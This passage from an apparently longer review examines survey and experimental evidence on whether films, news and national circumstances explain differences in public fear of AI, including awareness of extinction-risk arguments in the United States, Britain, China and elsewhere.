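| Japan | 508 | 51% unsure | 76% | Mostly negative |
| United States | 511 | 51% yes | 42% | Mostly negative |

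People in all four countries also wrote about the danger that bad people would use AI for bad purposes, which the four descriptions had left out. This concern was especially common among Americans, who often also worried that the machines would malfunction. Bode and colleagues conclude that the Terminator may influence people less than many assume.

Four countries are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in their armies, neighbours and history as well as their films. The Indian respondents answered in English, so they were probably better educated than most of their compatriots. Bode and colleagues interpreted the answers rather than analysing them statistically, so they did not test whether individuals who knew the uprising narrative were more likely to dislike AI weapons. Such a test would have shown only a correlation, but it would have addressed the question more directly than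 comparing four national groups.

### Why people cannot say what influenced them

People cannot always say which stories changed their minds, which makes the matter much harder to settle. In India, 57% of respondents said popular culture had influenced their view on regulating AI weapons. But when asked to explain, half of the Indian respondents answered "I don't know", and another 15% gave answers that Bode and colleagues could not use, including some that a chatbot seems to have written. So at least 22% of the Indian respondents (57 + 50 + 15 − 100) reported an influence but could not or would not describe it.

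People rarely observe how they form their opinions. Someone who read about a drone strike at 15 and saw *The Terminator* at 16 cannot work out how much each contributed to an opinion at 40. A question about films also suggests films as a cause and mentions no others. Bode and colleagues admit that their questions demanded a lot of introspection. The Japanese habit of avoiding extreme answers may partly explain why so many Japanese respondents were unsure.

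Negi, Negi and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, found an even higher figure among 151 students and scholars at the Central University of Jammu in India, 67.5% of whom agreed that science-fiction films had significantly affected their views of AI. But 51% watched such films no more than twice a year, and some of them never did, so at least 18.5% of the sample reported a significant effect from films they seldom or never watched. They may have been thinking of one memorable film, or they may just have agreed with a statement that sounded reasonable. The researchers distributed the survey by email and WhatsApp. Fewer than a quarter of those eligible responded, and two-thirds of the respondents were studying computing. The survey is therefore very weak evidence about Indians in general.

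People can also underestimate the influence of films. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest. Eight said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves during the interview.

### Films as a shared vocabulary

The Budapest interviews are the best evidence on how people use films when they think about AI. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 30 students in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and another 30 in 2024–25. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The students imagined the best and worst futures with AI and robots, whether or not they thought them likely, and separately said what they expected to happen.

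Fifty of the 60 participants mentioned science fiction before anyone asked about it, though only 15 said they liked the genre. When asked to imagine a terrible future, one student replied, "Like the Matrix!" Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." People who had never watched the film had learned its plot from jokes, pictures and conversations, as one would expect if films supply a shared vocabulary. This is a problem for researchers who measure exposure by counting the films a person has seen, because people who have seen none cannot be treated as unexposed.

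The students described bad futures in vivid detail, with wars, dictatorships and ruined cities. Their good futures were vague, or much like the present with better household appliances. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and attribute it to the lack of hopeful stories to draw on. But the gap is in what people can picture, rather than what they expect. Most of the students thought the films were exaggerated and that anything so extreme would happen in 100 or 200 years, if at all. They found moderately good futures, in which robots do the chores, more realistic. Still, only six dismissed science fiction as completely unrealistic. Most thought it contained some truth, for instance about becoming too dependent on machines.

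Films even made a few of the students more positive about AI, because they found the constant gloom unfair. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like the plot of a film. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* similarly argues that Hollywood's heroes and killer robots give audiences the impression that an AI takeover belongs in superhero films. If these arguments are right, *The Terminator* may have made some people less afraid of losing control of AI.

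The students interviewed after the release of ChatGPT relied less on science fiction. They had used AI themselves and talked more about misinformation, jobs and fairness. Some thought a machine that could hold a conversation made the films look more plausible, while others thought using one showed how exaggerated the films were. If experience replaces films as a source of ideas about AI, evidence from before 2022 may overstate how much films influence people now.

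Sixty students in one city cannot represent Hungary or other countries. But their answers clearly show the influence of American films, since none mentioned any Hungarian science fiction. In a separate review of earlier research, Pintér (2026) also concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for AI, and that its effect on their views is complex and depends heavily on context.

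A Polish survey provides only weak evidence that films cause fear. SWPS University describes a report by its students on AI in popular culture, for which Ipsos interviewed a representative sample of 1,008 Poles in May 2023. Their biggest worries were AI in human form (48%), AI that no longer depends on people (47%) and close relationships between people and AI (45%). Few Poles can have met a humanoid robot by 2023, so the first fear probably comes partly from film or television. The second could just as well have come from the news, because the Future of Life Institute's open letter had appeared two months earlier. The published results do not compare people who watched many films with those who watched few, and a questionnaire for a report on popular culture may have prompted people to think of film plots. When asked about particular uses of AI, about 25–30% were equally hopeful and concerned.

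### Headlines about human extinction

The evidence on news is better, because headlines are short and researchers can test them on thousands of people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. A control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

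The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. An increase of 0.25 is equivalent to a quarter of the readers moving up one point and the rest not moving. On a ten-point scale, which the third experiment also used, the increase was 0.31 and was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They tested 69 across the three experiments, so a few would probably look significant by chance alone.

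Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. They found no consistent sign of it:

| Effect of extinction headlines on views of immediate harms | First result | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
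| Their impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

In all the groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts this as evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals from immediate harms. But it notes that such talk could still divert the attention and money of governments and other institutions.

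The headlines about extinction did not reliably make people think worse of AI in other ways, which matters just as much for the story explanation. Much of the worry that pollsters record in rich countries is about jobs and misinformation. If reading about extinction hardly affects those worries, extinction coverage is unlikely to be their main source.

These results are about beliefs more than fear. The main questions were about what AI could do, how likely that was and how much it would matter, and a person can come to see a danger as greater without feeling more afraid. People also rarely read five headlines in a row on the same subject, though that is still little exposure compared with months of coverage.

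### Messages that campaigners tested

Campaigners want to know which fears lead people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* comes from people who work for advocacy and campaigning organisations and want stronger rules on AI, so they had no obvious reason to play down the danger. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This forced people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they could have called everything important.

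Messages about jobs and children ranked highest overall and messages about existential risk ranked last, but the detailed results are a little less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with older people and Trump voters, so Americans do not ignore every message about mass death. They may find a weapon easier to picture than a superintelligence, or they may have been thinking about war already.

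The test only measures how the six themes compare, so existential risk could come last even if people found all of them frightening. A message may also terrify people without seeming compelling, because they can't think of anything to do about it. The test is therefore good evidence that warnings about extinction are a poor way to recruit Americans to a campaign, but much weaker evidence that these warnings don't frighten them.

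The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and this message test are compatible. Extinction headlines can make people slightly more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, even if they still care more about their jobs and their children.

### Lasting effects, and readers outside the West

Differences between countries in attitudes to AI persist for years, so stories can explain them only if the stories' effects last or if people encounter new stories often enough to renew those effects. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions right after people read the headlines, and Young and Carpenter measured the effect of a reminder within a single survey. Of the experiments on AI and robots described here, only the one with *Robot & Frank* followed up with its participants. Two weeks later, they still had a clearer idea of the robot, but there was no lasting change in whether they wanted one.

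Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can cover longer periods, though they cannot prove what caused a change. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, followed a national panel of Americans. People's use of technology news predicted changes in their support for AI. Science-fiction viewing did so only in combination with other things, which fits poorly with the idea that years of watching science fiction steadily make people more hostile to AI. People who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as social progress, but also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box, so the news seems to have given them reasons for both hope and fear.

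The warnings of 2023 offered a test of whether a burst of alarming news has lasting effects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that, in various polls up to 2025, concern about losing control of AI held steady at around 60%, and that Google searches for "AI extinction" remained very rare. If the warnings had made people more afraid in the long run, concern should have kept growing or at least settled at a higher level. But the polls asked different questions, and most people had no settled opinion of AI before ChatGPT, so a rise in early 2023 would be hard to detect.

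Nearly all the experiments took place in the West. Young and Carpenter, Bingaman and colleagues, and the campaigners tested Americans; Hoes and Gilardi tested Americans and Britons; and Appel and colleagues tested students in Germany. Kessler, Mahl and colleagues found a similar imbalance in *All eyez on AI*, their review of 35 articles on AI and science communication from 2002 to 2024. Most of that research was about Western countries.

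A headline may affect readers in Lagos and Chicago differently. Someone who has never heard the idea that AI could end humanity may react more strongly than an American who has heard it many times, or may dismiss it as foreign exaggeration. Viewers in Osaka who grew up with *Astro Boy* may see a killer robot as an exception, while viewers elsewhere may see it as typical. Running the same experiment in several languages, with the same headlines or film, and questioning participants again a few months later would show whether reactions differ in these ways.

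## How many people know the arguments about AI catastrophe, country by country

Headline experiments show how people react just after reading that AI could end humanity, but not how many people have come across the idea in ordinary life. Pollsters have tried to measure this, mostly in the United States. Their figures for Americans alone range from 4% to 73%, and much of that range comes from differences in how the questions were worded.

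Awareness, agreement and worry do not always go together. A retired engineer may know the catastrophic-risk argument from several books about superintelligence and think it is nonsense. Her neighbour may believe that AI will probably kill everyone but hardly ever think about it. Pollsters seldom ask people to explain why AI might escape control, so the evidence on awareness is indirect.

### The same public, from 4% to 73%

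In the spring of 2023, three organisations asked Americans about AI and extinction: the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that wants more people to know about the danger; Rethink Priorities, a think tank with ties to effective altruism; and YouGov, the polling company that later ran the nine-country survey.

| Question | Result | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Which three events could cause human extinction? (no list) | 12% named AI | Existential Risk Observatory |
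| Which of these causes is the most likely? (short list) | 4% chose AI | Rethink Priorities |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction within 10 years? | 9% at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities |
| How likely is it within 50 years? | 22% at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities |
| How likely is it, with no time limit? | 44% very or somewhat likely | YouGov |
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |
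| How much do you worry in daily life about AI's negative effects? | 28% a fair amount or more | Rethink Priorities |

The gap between 4% and 46% must come largely from the questions, because opinion cannot have moved that far in a few weeks. The 4% comes from a question that let people choose only one cause of extinction, and 42% chose nuclear war. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% from nuclear war and 9% from AI would not be counted in the 4%. Answers also depend on the time limit. The share who thought extinction at least moderately likely more than doubled when Rethink Priorities extended the period from 10 years to 50. YouGov set no limit and got twice the 50-year figure, though "somewhat likely" may also be an easier answer to give than "moderately likely".

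Rethink Priorities points out that people who say they are "concerned" about extinction from AI may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that the thought makes them anxious. It therefore asked Americans how much they worry in daily life about AI's negative effects, and 72% said only a little or not at all. Because the question covered all negative effects, the share who worry about extinction in daily life is presumably smaller than 28%.

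Polls from 2026 differ just as much. In Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In a YouGov poll (2026), 45% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In September, after a summer of news about rogue AI agents, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of this, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

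Some of this increase may be real, but the same person could give all of these answers. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might call it unlikely, rate the risk as moderate and be very concerned. It is also much easier to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race.

Even naming AI may change how people answer. In March 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, while 45% were concerned that AI would. Since AI is a technology, at least as many people should logically be concerned about the broader threat. The gap is small enough to be chance, but people may also find a named threat easier to picture.

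People who worry about human survival may fear human misuse of AI rather than an AI uprising. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In a large Anthropic survey, Americans also mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

### How many people think of AI unprompted

The Existential Risk Observatory has the longest series of surveys on awareness. It asks people to list, from most to least probable, three events that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers counts as aware, but "technology" alone is too vague to count. Each survey has about 300 participants, all adults in the United States who are fluent in English. The Observatory recruits them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

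| Date | Named AI | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 points |
| Later in 2026 | 34% | ±5 points |

The margins of error are calculated from the sample size and would be correct only if the participants were a random sample of Americans, which they are not. The increase between 2023 and 2024 could easily be due to chance, but the two most recent increases are probably too large to be explained that way.

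In the post announcing the 24% result, Otto called the method rough because some participants do not take every question seriously and some contradict themselves. Otto did not think the 24% meant much by itself, and the Observatory later said the same of the 34%, though it has more confidence in the upward trend. The Observatory campaigns for awareness, so it has a reason to welcome an increase, but it used the same question and the same coding rule throughout.

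The open question measures what comes to mind, which is different from what people know. Someone who writes "robots" after watching *The Terminator* counts as aware, while an expert who understands the argument but considers nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more likely does not. People recognise many ideas they would not think of unprompted. In Cave and colleagues' 2019 British survey, 44% of those who had heard of AI recognised the idea that computers might become more powerful than us.

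Two surveys in Britain produced very different figures. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, lists the Observatory's figure for awareness as 19% in both Britain and the Netherlands. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, put almost the same question to 1,452 people in Britain, and only 9% named AI. They also used Prolific, but their sample was much larger and they weighted the answers by age, education, vote and other characteristics to match the population. The difference between the two British figures is as large as the latest increase in the American series, so comparisons between countries are unreliable when different teams produced the figures.

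Elsey and Moss's respondents mentioned climate change (58%), nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%) far more often than AI. A quarter mentioned asteroids and other cosmic events. When YouGov gave Britons a list of causes in 2023, about 17% chose AI, nearly twice the share that named it unprompted. The list should have lowered AI's share, because people chose only about two causes from it but usually gave three answers to the open question.

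Elsey and Moss suggest that people may find the idea plausible when someone mentions it but not think of it themselves, or that they may think of it but fear looking silly if they say so. Rethink Priorities has a little evidence for the second explanation. Americans estimated on average that 18% of their compatriots thought extinction from AI within 10 years at least moderately likely, twice the 9% who thought so themselves. But people may just be bad at guessing what others believe.

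In the United States, the open question produced the higher figure. In August 2025, 16% of Americans chose AI from YouGov's list, and in December 24% of the Observatory's participants named it without a list. Awareness may have grown between the two surveys, and the Observatory's samples may also include unusually many people who follow AI. If its American figure is too high by the same proportion as its British one seems to be, the true figure for December was closer to 11%.

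### Nine Western countries and one list

YouGov's list allows a fairer comparison between countries, because people in all nine saw the same options at the same time. They could choose up to three of 11 causes of extinction, from nuclear war to zombies. Depending on the country, 9–16% chose robots or AI and 53–65% chose nuclear war. The United States was at the top of the range for AI, at 16% (YouGov 2025, detailed American results).

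Public opinion in the nine countries differs by at most seven points on extinction. It differs far more on AI's benefits and its effect on job security. YouGov describes English speakers as more negative on most subjects but mentions no such divide on extinction. If warnings about extinction were the main reason for English speakers' more negative views, we would expect a larger gap on this question than on the others.

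Limiting people to three choices can understate their concern about AI, because each choice leaves less room for the rest. In the American results, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI, but this doesn't show that Republicans fear it more. Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change (56%, against 12% of Republicans), which left fewer of them with a choice for AI. When people were asked about AI directly, the order was reversed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned in 2026. Elsey and Moss suspect a similar effect among supporters of Reform, a right-wing British party, who mentioned climate change less and AI more than other voters. For the same reason, a public that is very worried about the climate could seem less worried about AI than it is.

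Questions about priorities give much higher figures. PauseAI lists an Australian poll in which 80% considered the risk from AI a global priority and 64% wanted the government to focus on catastrophic outcomes, compared with 25% for job losses. But in YouGov's survey, no more than 16% of Australians put AI among their top three causes of extinction. People can want the government to prevent a disaster they consider unlikely. PauseAI wants strict regulation, so it has little reason to list polls in which the public seemed indifferent.

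### Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. These are China's most prestigious universities, and many of their graduates will have influence over how the country uses AI. Several questions followed American polls closely, so a comparison is possible:

| | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults, 2023 |
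|---|---|---|
| AI's rank among causes of extinction | Last | Last |
| AI as a threat to the human race | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed | 44% thought extinction likely |
| Worry in daily life about AI's effects | 31% worried | 28% worried a fair amount or more |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% agreed | 67% at least moderately likely |
| Six-month pause in developing large AI systems | 35% for, 43% against | 51% for, 25% against |

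The American figure for extinction comes from YouGov and the others from Rethink Priorities.

The Chinese students were much calmer than Americans on the direct question about the human race. The real gap may be wider, because the students judged only whether AI could eventually pose a threat, which is a weaker claim than extinction. But the ranking shows no difference, and a slightly larger share of the students than of Americans worried in daily life. A journalist could therefore accurately report either that the Chinese students were calmer or that the two groups were similar, depending on the row chosen.

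When the students ranked the dangers of AI itself, existential risk came third overall, after surveillance and misinformation, and received the second-most first-choice votes, behind surveillance. This is compatible with ranking AI last among the causes of extinction, because a student can think that AI will probably be safe and that extinction is still one of the worst things it might cause.

Many of the philosophers Bing Song describes doubt that machines could outthink people, but half of the students expected AI to become more intelligent than humans. Only 17% agreed that it could threaten the human race, so at least a third of all the students expected AI to surpass humans without agreeing that it was a threat. This fits Song's argument that a more capable being need not be an enemy, but it also fits ordinary optimism about technology, since 80% of the students thought AI would do more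 good than harm.

These students don't represent China's population. They are young, highly educated and likely to benefit from AI, and about 60% were men. Corvino and Li reached them through online forums open only to each university's students. A factory worker in Henan might be more afraid of AI or might never have thought about extinction. Comparing elite students with all American adults also mixes the effects of nationality with those of age and education. A sample from Harvard and Stanford would be a better match.

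Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used the Chinese for "frontier AI", which may suggest an advanced product more than an upheaval. The question about the human race asked how worried students were, but the published results give the shares who agreed or disagreed, so it is unclear whether the 17% reflects belief, worry or both.

Political caution may have influenced some answers. The survey was anonymous, but students gave a WeChat ID to receive a small payment, and some may have wondered who could link it to their replies. Careful students might also hesitate to call AI, a national priority, a threat to humanity. Corvino and Li think caution was most likely to affect answers about regulation and cooperation with the United States. Among the students, 85% supported government regulation, as the government would wish. But many Americans also want regulation,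 so the students may have been sincere.

How cautious Chinese respondents appear about AI also depends on the wording of the question. Corvino and Li cite a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research group in Beijing, in which 27% of respondents supported a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The same group found that 91% supported mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for AI models used in social services.

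### Fifteen countries and 80,508 Claude users

In 2026, the British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people, covering many of the countries missing from YouGov's survey. Just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. GZERO Media reports that losing control of advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse, and that many respondents described AI that "takes control".

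People described these scenarios in their own words, which is better evidence of awareness than choosing "loss of control" from a list would be. The 15 countries included India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Vietnam as well as the United States, Britain and Japan. But the results are reported only as "many", with no count for each country, so it is unclear whether Nigerians mention the idea as often as Britons. People who said AI "takes control" might also have meant anything from a robot army to a bank letting software refuse loans.

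Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* has more detail, although all its participants were users of the company's chatbot, Claude. In December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 159 countries and 70 languages. It asked first about their hopes and then about how AI might develop in ways that went against their values. Claude also sorted the answers into categories, and one interview could fall into several.

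Existential risk came up in 6.7% of the interviews, the lowest figure among the 13 main concerns, compared with 26.7% for unreliability and 22.3% for jobs and the economy. Bias and harm to children, which were not among the 13, came up even less often. The existential risk category covered uncontrollable or misaligned AI as well as extinction. Another 21.9% were concerned about human autonomy, including AI that makes decisions without oversight. Some of those people may have had a milder loss of control in mind, so the figure for existential risk depends on how Anthropic separated the two categories.

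The regional pattern resembles the one in general polls. Users in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and South and Central America tended to raise fewer concerns, and they focused more on unreliability and jobs than on abstract dangers such as existential risk. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18% had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America. Existential risk may come up less often in Africa partly because people there raise fewer concerns about AI in general.

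East Asians talked less about governance and surveillance than people in any other region and more about losing the ability to think for themselves. The Tsinghua and Peking students put surveillance first, but the two results do not contradict each other. Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, so its roughly 10,000 East Asian interviews came mostly from elsewhere.

IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern* quotes Divy Thakkar, a Google DeepMind researcher, who doubted the study because of possible selection bias. People who dislike or fear AI are less likely to use Claude, and almost half the participants lived in North America or Western Europe. Asking about hopes first may also have made people more cheerful. But Claude users probably know more than most people about arguments over AI safety, because Anthropic often discusses them.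 The 6.7% could therefore be lower or higher than the figure for the general public.

### Language, wealth and the news

The Observatory's figures show no sign that awareness of AI catastrophe is highest where English is the main language. It should be if people learned about the subject mainly from English-language films and news. In the Observatory's early surveys, 11% of Dutch participants named AI, compared with 7% of Americans. PauseAI's later figures are 19% for both the Netherlands and Britain and 15% for the United States. These differences are small, and the Dutch speak English so well that many of them read the same news.

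The Observatory's figures cover only these three countries, all of them rich, and leave out China, India, Japan and all of Africa. This is a serious gap, because Japan could help separate the effects of language from those of wealth, and India and Nigeria have many people who follow the news in English but are much poorer than Americans.

Wealth probably affects how many people know the arguments, if only because people who have hardly heard of AI cannot know much about how it might cause a catastrophe. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, far fewer people in India and Kenya than in rich countries had heard a lot about AI. But African users of Claude, who know about AI and in many cases probably use it in English, also talked less about existential risk in Anthropic's interviews, which suggests that low exposure is not the only reason. People with urgent worries about money may know the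 argument but not think it worth mentioning.

News coverage is a plausible cause of the increases in the American series, but the timing only partly fits. Awareness rose from 7% to 12% between December 2022 and April 2023, when ChatGPT and the Future of Life Institute's letter were both in the news. By April 2024, almost a year after the Center for AI Safety's well-known statement on extinction, awareness had risen by only three more points, which could be chance. The statement seems to have had little effect on what first comes to people's minds.

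The largest increases came after April 2024. The Observatory guesses that the latest one is explained by faster progress in AI and the coverage of rogue AI in summer 2026. The effects of news and progress are hard to separate, because journalists write more about AI when it does something surprising, and people can also see for themselves what it can do. Five surveys in one country are too few to decide between these explanations.

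### Does awareness lead to worry?

In the United States, awareness of the danger grew without a matching increase in concern. The share of the Observatory's participants who named AI rose from 12% in April 2023 to 24% in December 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race went from 46% to 45%. If more people were learning about the danger and becoming afraid, the share who were concerned should have risen too.

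One reason concern did not rise with awareness may be that people can become concerned when they hear the question. In 2023, at most about a quarter of the people concerned about AI had named it unprompted. The rest did not need to have the idea already in mind. Greater awareness may mean that people who would already have been concerned when asked about an AI catastrophe now think of it unprompted.

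Concern has since risen among liberals, from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, but has hardly moved among conservatives. Liberals are about a quarter of Americans, so this alone should add nearly five points to the national figure. Both groups can see the same films, so anyone who attributes the rise to films would have to explain why only one group became more concerned. But in Quinnipiac's September poll, the share of Americans who expect AI to do them more harm than good had changed little since March, despite the warnings in between, so concern about extinction and pessimism about AI in everyday life do not seem to rise together.

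Using AI may increase the worry that it will end humanity. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about this, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But Gallup found that general worry about AI was lower among frequent users. Frequent users may like AI more and find it easier to believe that it could become dangerous, or they may just be younger and read more about it.

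Agreement does not reliably lead to worry either. In Jain's poll of 3,008 voters, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but 25% of all voters thought so and still did not place AI among their two most important issues. The remaining 2% or so did, which means that roughly 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Because the figures are rounded to whole numbers, even that small difference may not be real. An issue can matter to people without being in their top two, but expecting human extinction made surprisingly little difference to the ranking.

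People can also worry about something they think improbable. PauseAI cites a British poll by Public First in which people put the chance of extinction from AI at 9%, yet about half were very or somewhat worried. This is reasonable, since few people would board a plane with a 9% chance of crashing. But averages can mislead. Elsey and Moss mention an American survey in which the median estimate was about 15% but the most common answer was about 1%, so a middling average may combine many people who dismiss the idea with a minority who take it very seriously.

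Comparisons between countries cannot show whether awareness leads to worry, because the three countries with awareness figures are all among the more worried ones. The best evidence comes from individual Americans. Rethink Priorities found that expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted their worry in daily life more strongly than believing it might cause extinction. It suggests that people can imagine losing a job more easily than human extinction, and may also feel they can do something about losing a job.

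## Whether stories or circumstances explain the gap between countries

Stories may be partly responsible even if Americans worry mainly about ordinary harm, because stories can also make people expect ordinary harm. The last premise of the story explanation is that this effect is large enough, and other causes weak enough, to account for the difference between countries.

### How much stories would have to do

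In its spring 2025 survey, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50% of adults in the United States were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea.

There are no comparable figures for how many dark stories about AI Americans and South Koreans see, so this calculation is only an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose researchers grouped people by exposure, in steps from almost never coming across a dark story about AI to coming across one every week. Suppose also that each step up raised the share of people who are mainly concerned about AI by 3 points, about as much as a single frightening sentence lowered Americans' support for AI in an experiment. If Americans were on average one step above South Koreans, stories would explain 3 points of the 34-point gap, or 9%.

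Both assumptions could be wrong, so it helps to vary them:

| Effect of one step | Countries one step apart | Two steps apart | Three steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3 points (9% of the gap) | 6 points (18%) | 9 points (26%) |
| 5 points | 5 points (15%) | 10 points (29%) | 15 points (44%) |
| 10 points | 10 points (29%) | 20 points (59%) | 30 points (88%) |

Stories explain most of the gap only if one step has an effect of about 10 points and the countries are two or three steps apart. South Koreans watch many American films, so the countries may be less than one step apart in fiction, though their news coverage could differ more.

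How much of the gap stories could explain also depends on which survey answer we compare. In the same survey, 22% of South Koreans and 10% of Americans were mainly excited, a gap of only 12 points. If one step of exposure lowered excitement by 3 points, stories would explain a quarter of that gap. Stories more plausibly explain modest differences between countries than very large ones.

### People who never saw the film

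This sum includes only a story's effect on the people who see or read it. But an editor who grew up with *The Terminator* may illustrate an article about chatbots with a metal skull, a politician may mention Skynet in a speech, and friends may joke about it. So a film can also affect people who have never watched it, like the student in Budapest who knew the plot of *The Terminator* from other people.

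Suppose dark stories make viewers 3 percentage points more likely to be concerned about AI, and headlines, speeches and conversation that draw on those stories add another 4 points for everyone in the country. Comparing American viewers with non-viewers, or running an experiment within the country, would show only the 3-point effect, because both groups also see the headlines and hear the speeches. Yet if everyone in one country watched the stories and no one in another did, stories could contribute 7 points to the gap between the countries.

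These indirect effects may also shrink the gap, because they cross borders. Korean journalists report American warnings about AI, and Korean officials spread their own story about a race the country must not lose. An indirect effect can also be used to explain a gap of any size if no one says how to measure it. A testable version would predict that people worry more where journalists and politicians mention killer robots more often, even among people who seldom watch films.

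The sum also depends on each cause having the same effect regardless of the others. But a film about machines replacing people may frighten someone who has just lost a job much more than someone with a secure one. In that case, part of the gap comes from the film and the job market together, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

### What changed in 2023

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives six years of answers to the same question:

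| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came between 2022 and 2023, when concern rose by 14 points, mostly because fewer people gave the middle answer. A few new films that year could not have much changed what Americans had watched over four decades, and national wealth doesn't change that fast either. News coverage and AI products did change, because ChatGPT had just become available and the open letter and the statement on extinction followed within months.

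News about AI and AI products arrived together, so we can't use the trend in Americans' concern to tell their effects apart. But concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, even though the products have become far more capable and there was a lot of news about rogue AI agents in the summer of 2026. This is evidence against a simple version of either explanation. Perhaps many Americans formed an opinion in 2023 and have kept it.

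The jump also sets a rough limit on how much of the gap that year's news can explain. Even if coverage caused all 14 points of the jump, and nothing similar happened in South Korea, 20 points of the 34-point gap would remain. The rise was probably not confined to the United States, since Ipsos titled its mid-2023 survey of 31 countries *AI is making the world more nervous*.

Part of the gap between countries is older than ChatGPT. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed telephone interviews that Pew held with 32,330 people in 20 economies between December 2019 and March 2020. Among people who gave an opinion, 78% of South Koreans and 56% of Americans said AI had mostly been good for society. This 22-point difference existed more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so the warnings of 2023 cannot have caused it. Decades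 of films could have caused it, but so could any other long-standing difference between the two countries.

The same interviews make it harder to blame Hollywood for English speakers' pessimism about AI. In 2020 the share who called AI good for society was 59% in Australia, 57% in Canada, 56% in the United States and 54% in Britain, compared with 56% in the Netherlands, 54% in Germany and 43% in France. Yet by 2025 the French and the Germans were less negative than all four English-speaking publics in YouGov's survey. The questions and methods differed, so the reversal may not be real. If it is, something must have changed between the surveys, and that is more likely to be news, products or politics than a film tradition that was already old in 2020.

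### Wealth, jobs, trust and data centres

National wealth is the simplest alternative explanation to stories. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* cites Ipsos polling in which people in every country with an income per person below about $36,000 expected, on the whole, more benefits than drawbacks from AI, while the Americans, Swiss, Dutch and Norwegians were among the most cautious. It also cites a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries that found the same pattern. One proposed reason is that AI could modernise industries and make up for missing skills in poorer countries, whereas people in richer ones mostly see a threat to jobs. Expected growth may also matter, because people whose lives have improved quickly alongside new technology have some reason to expect further improvement.

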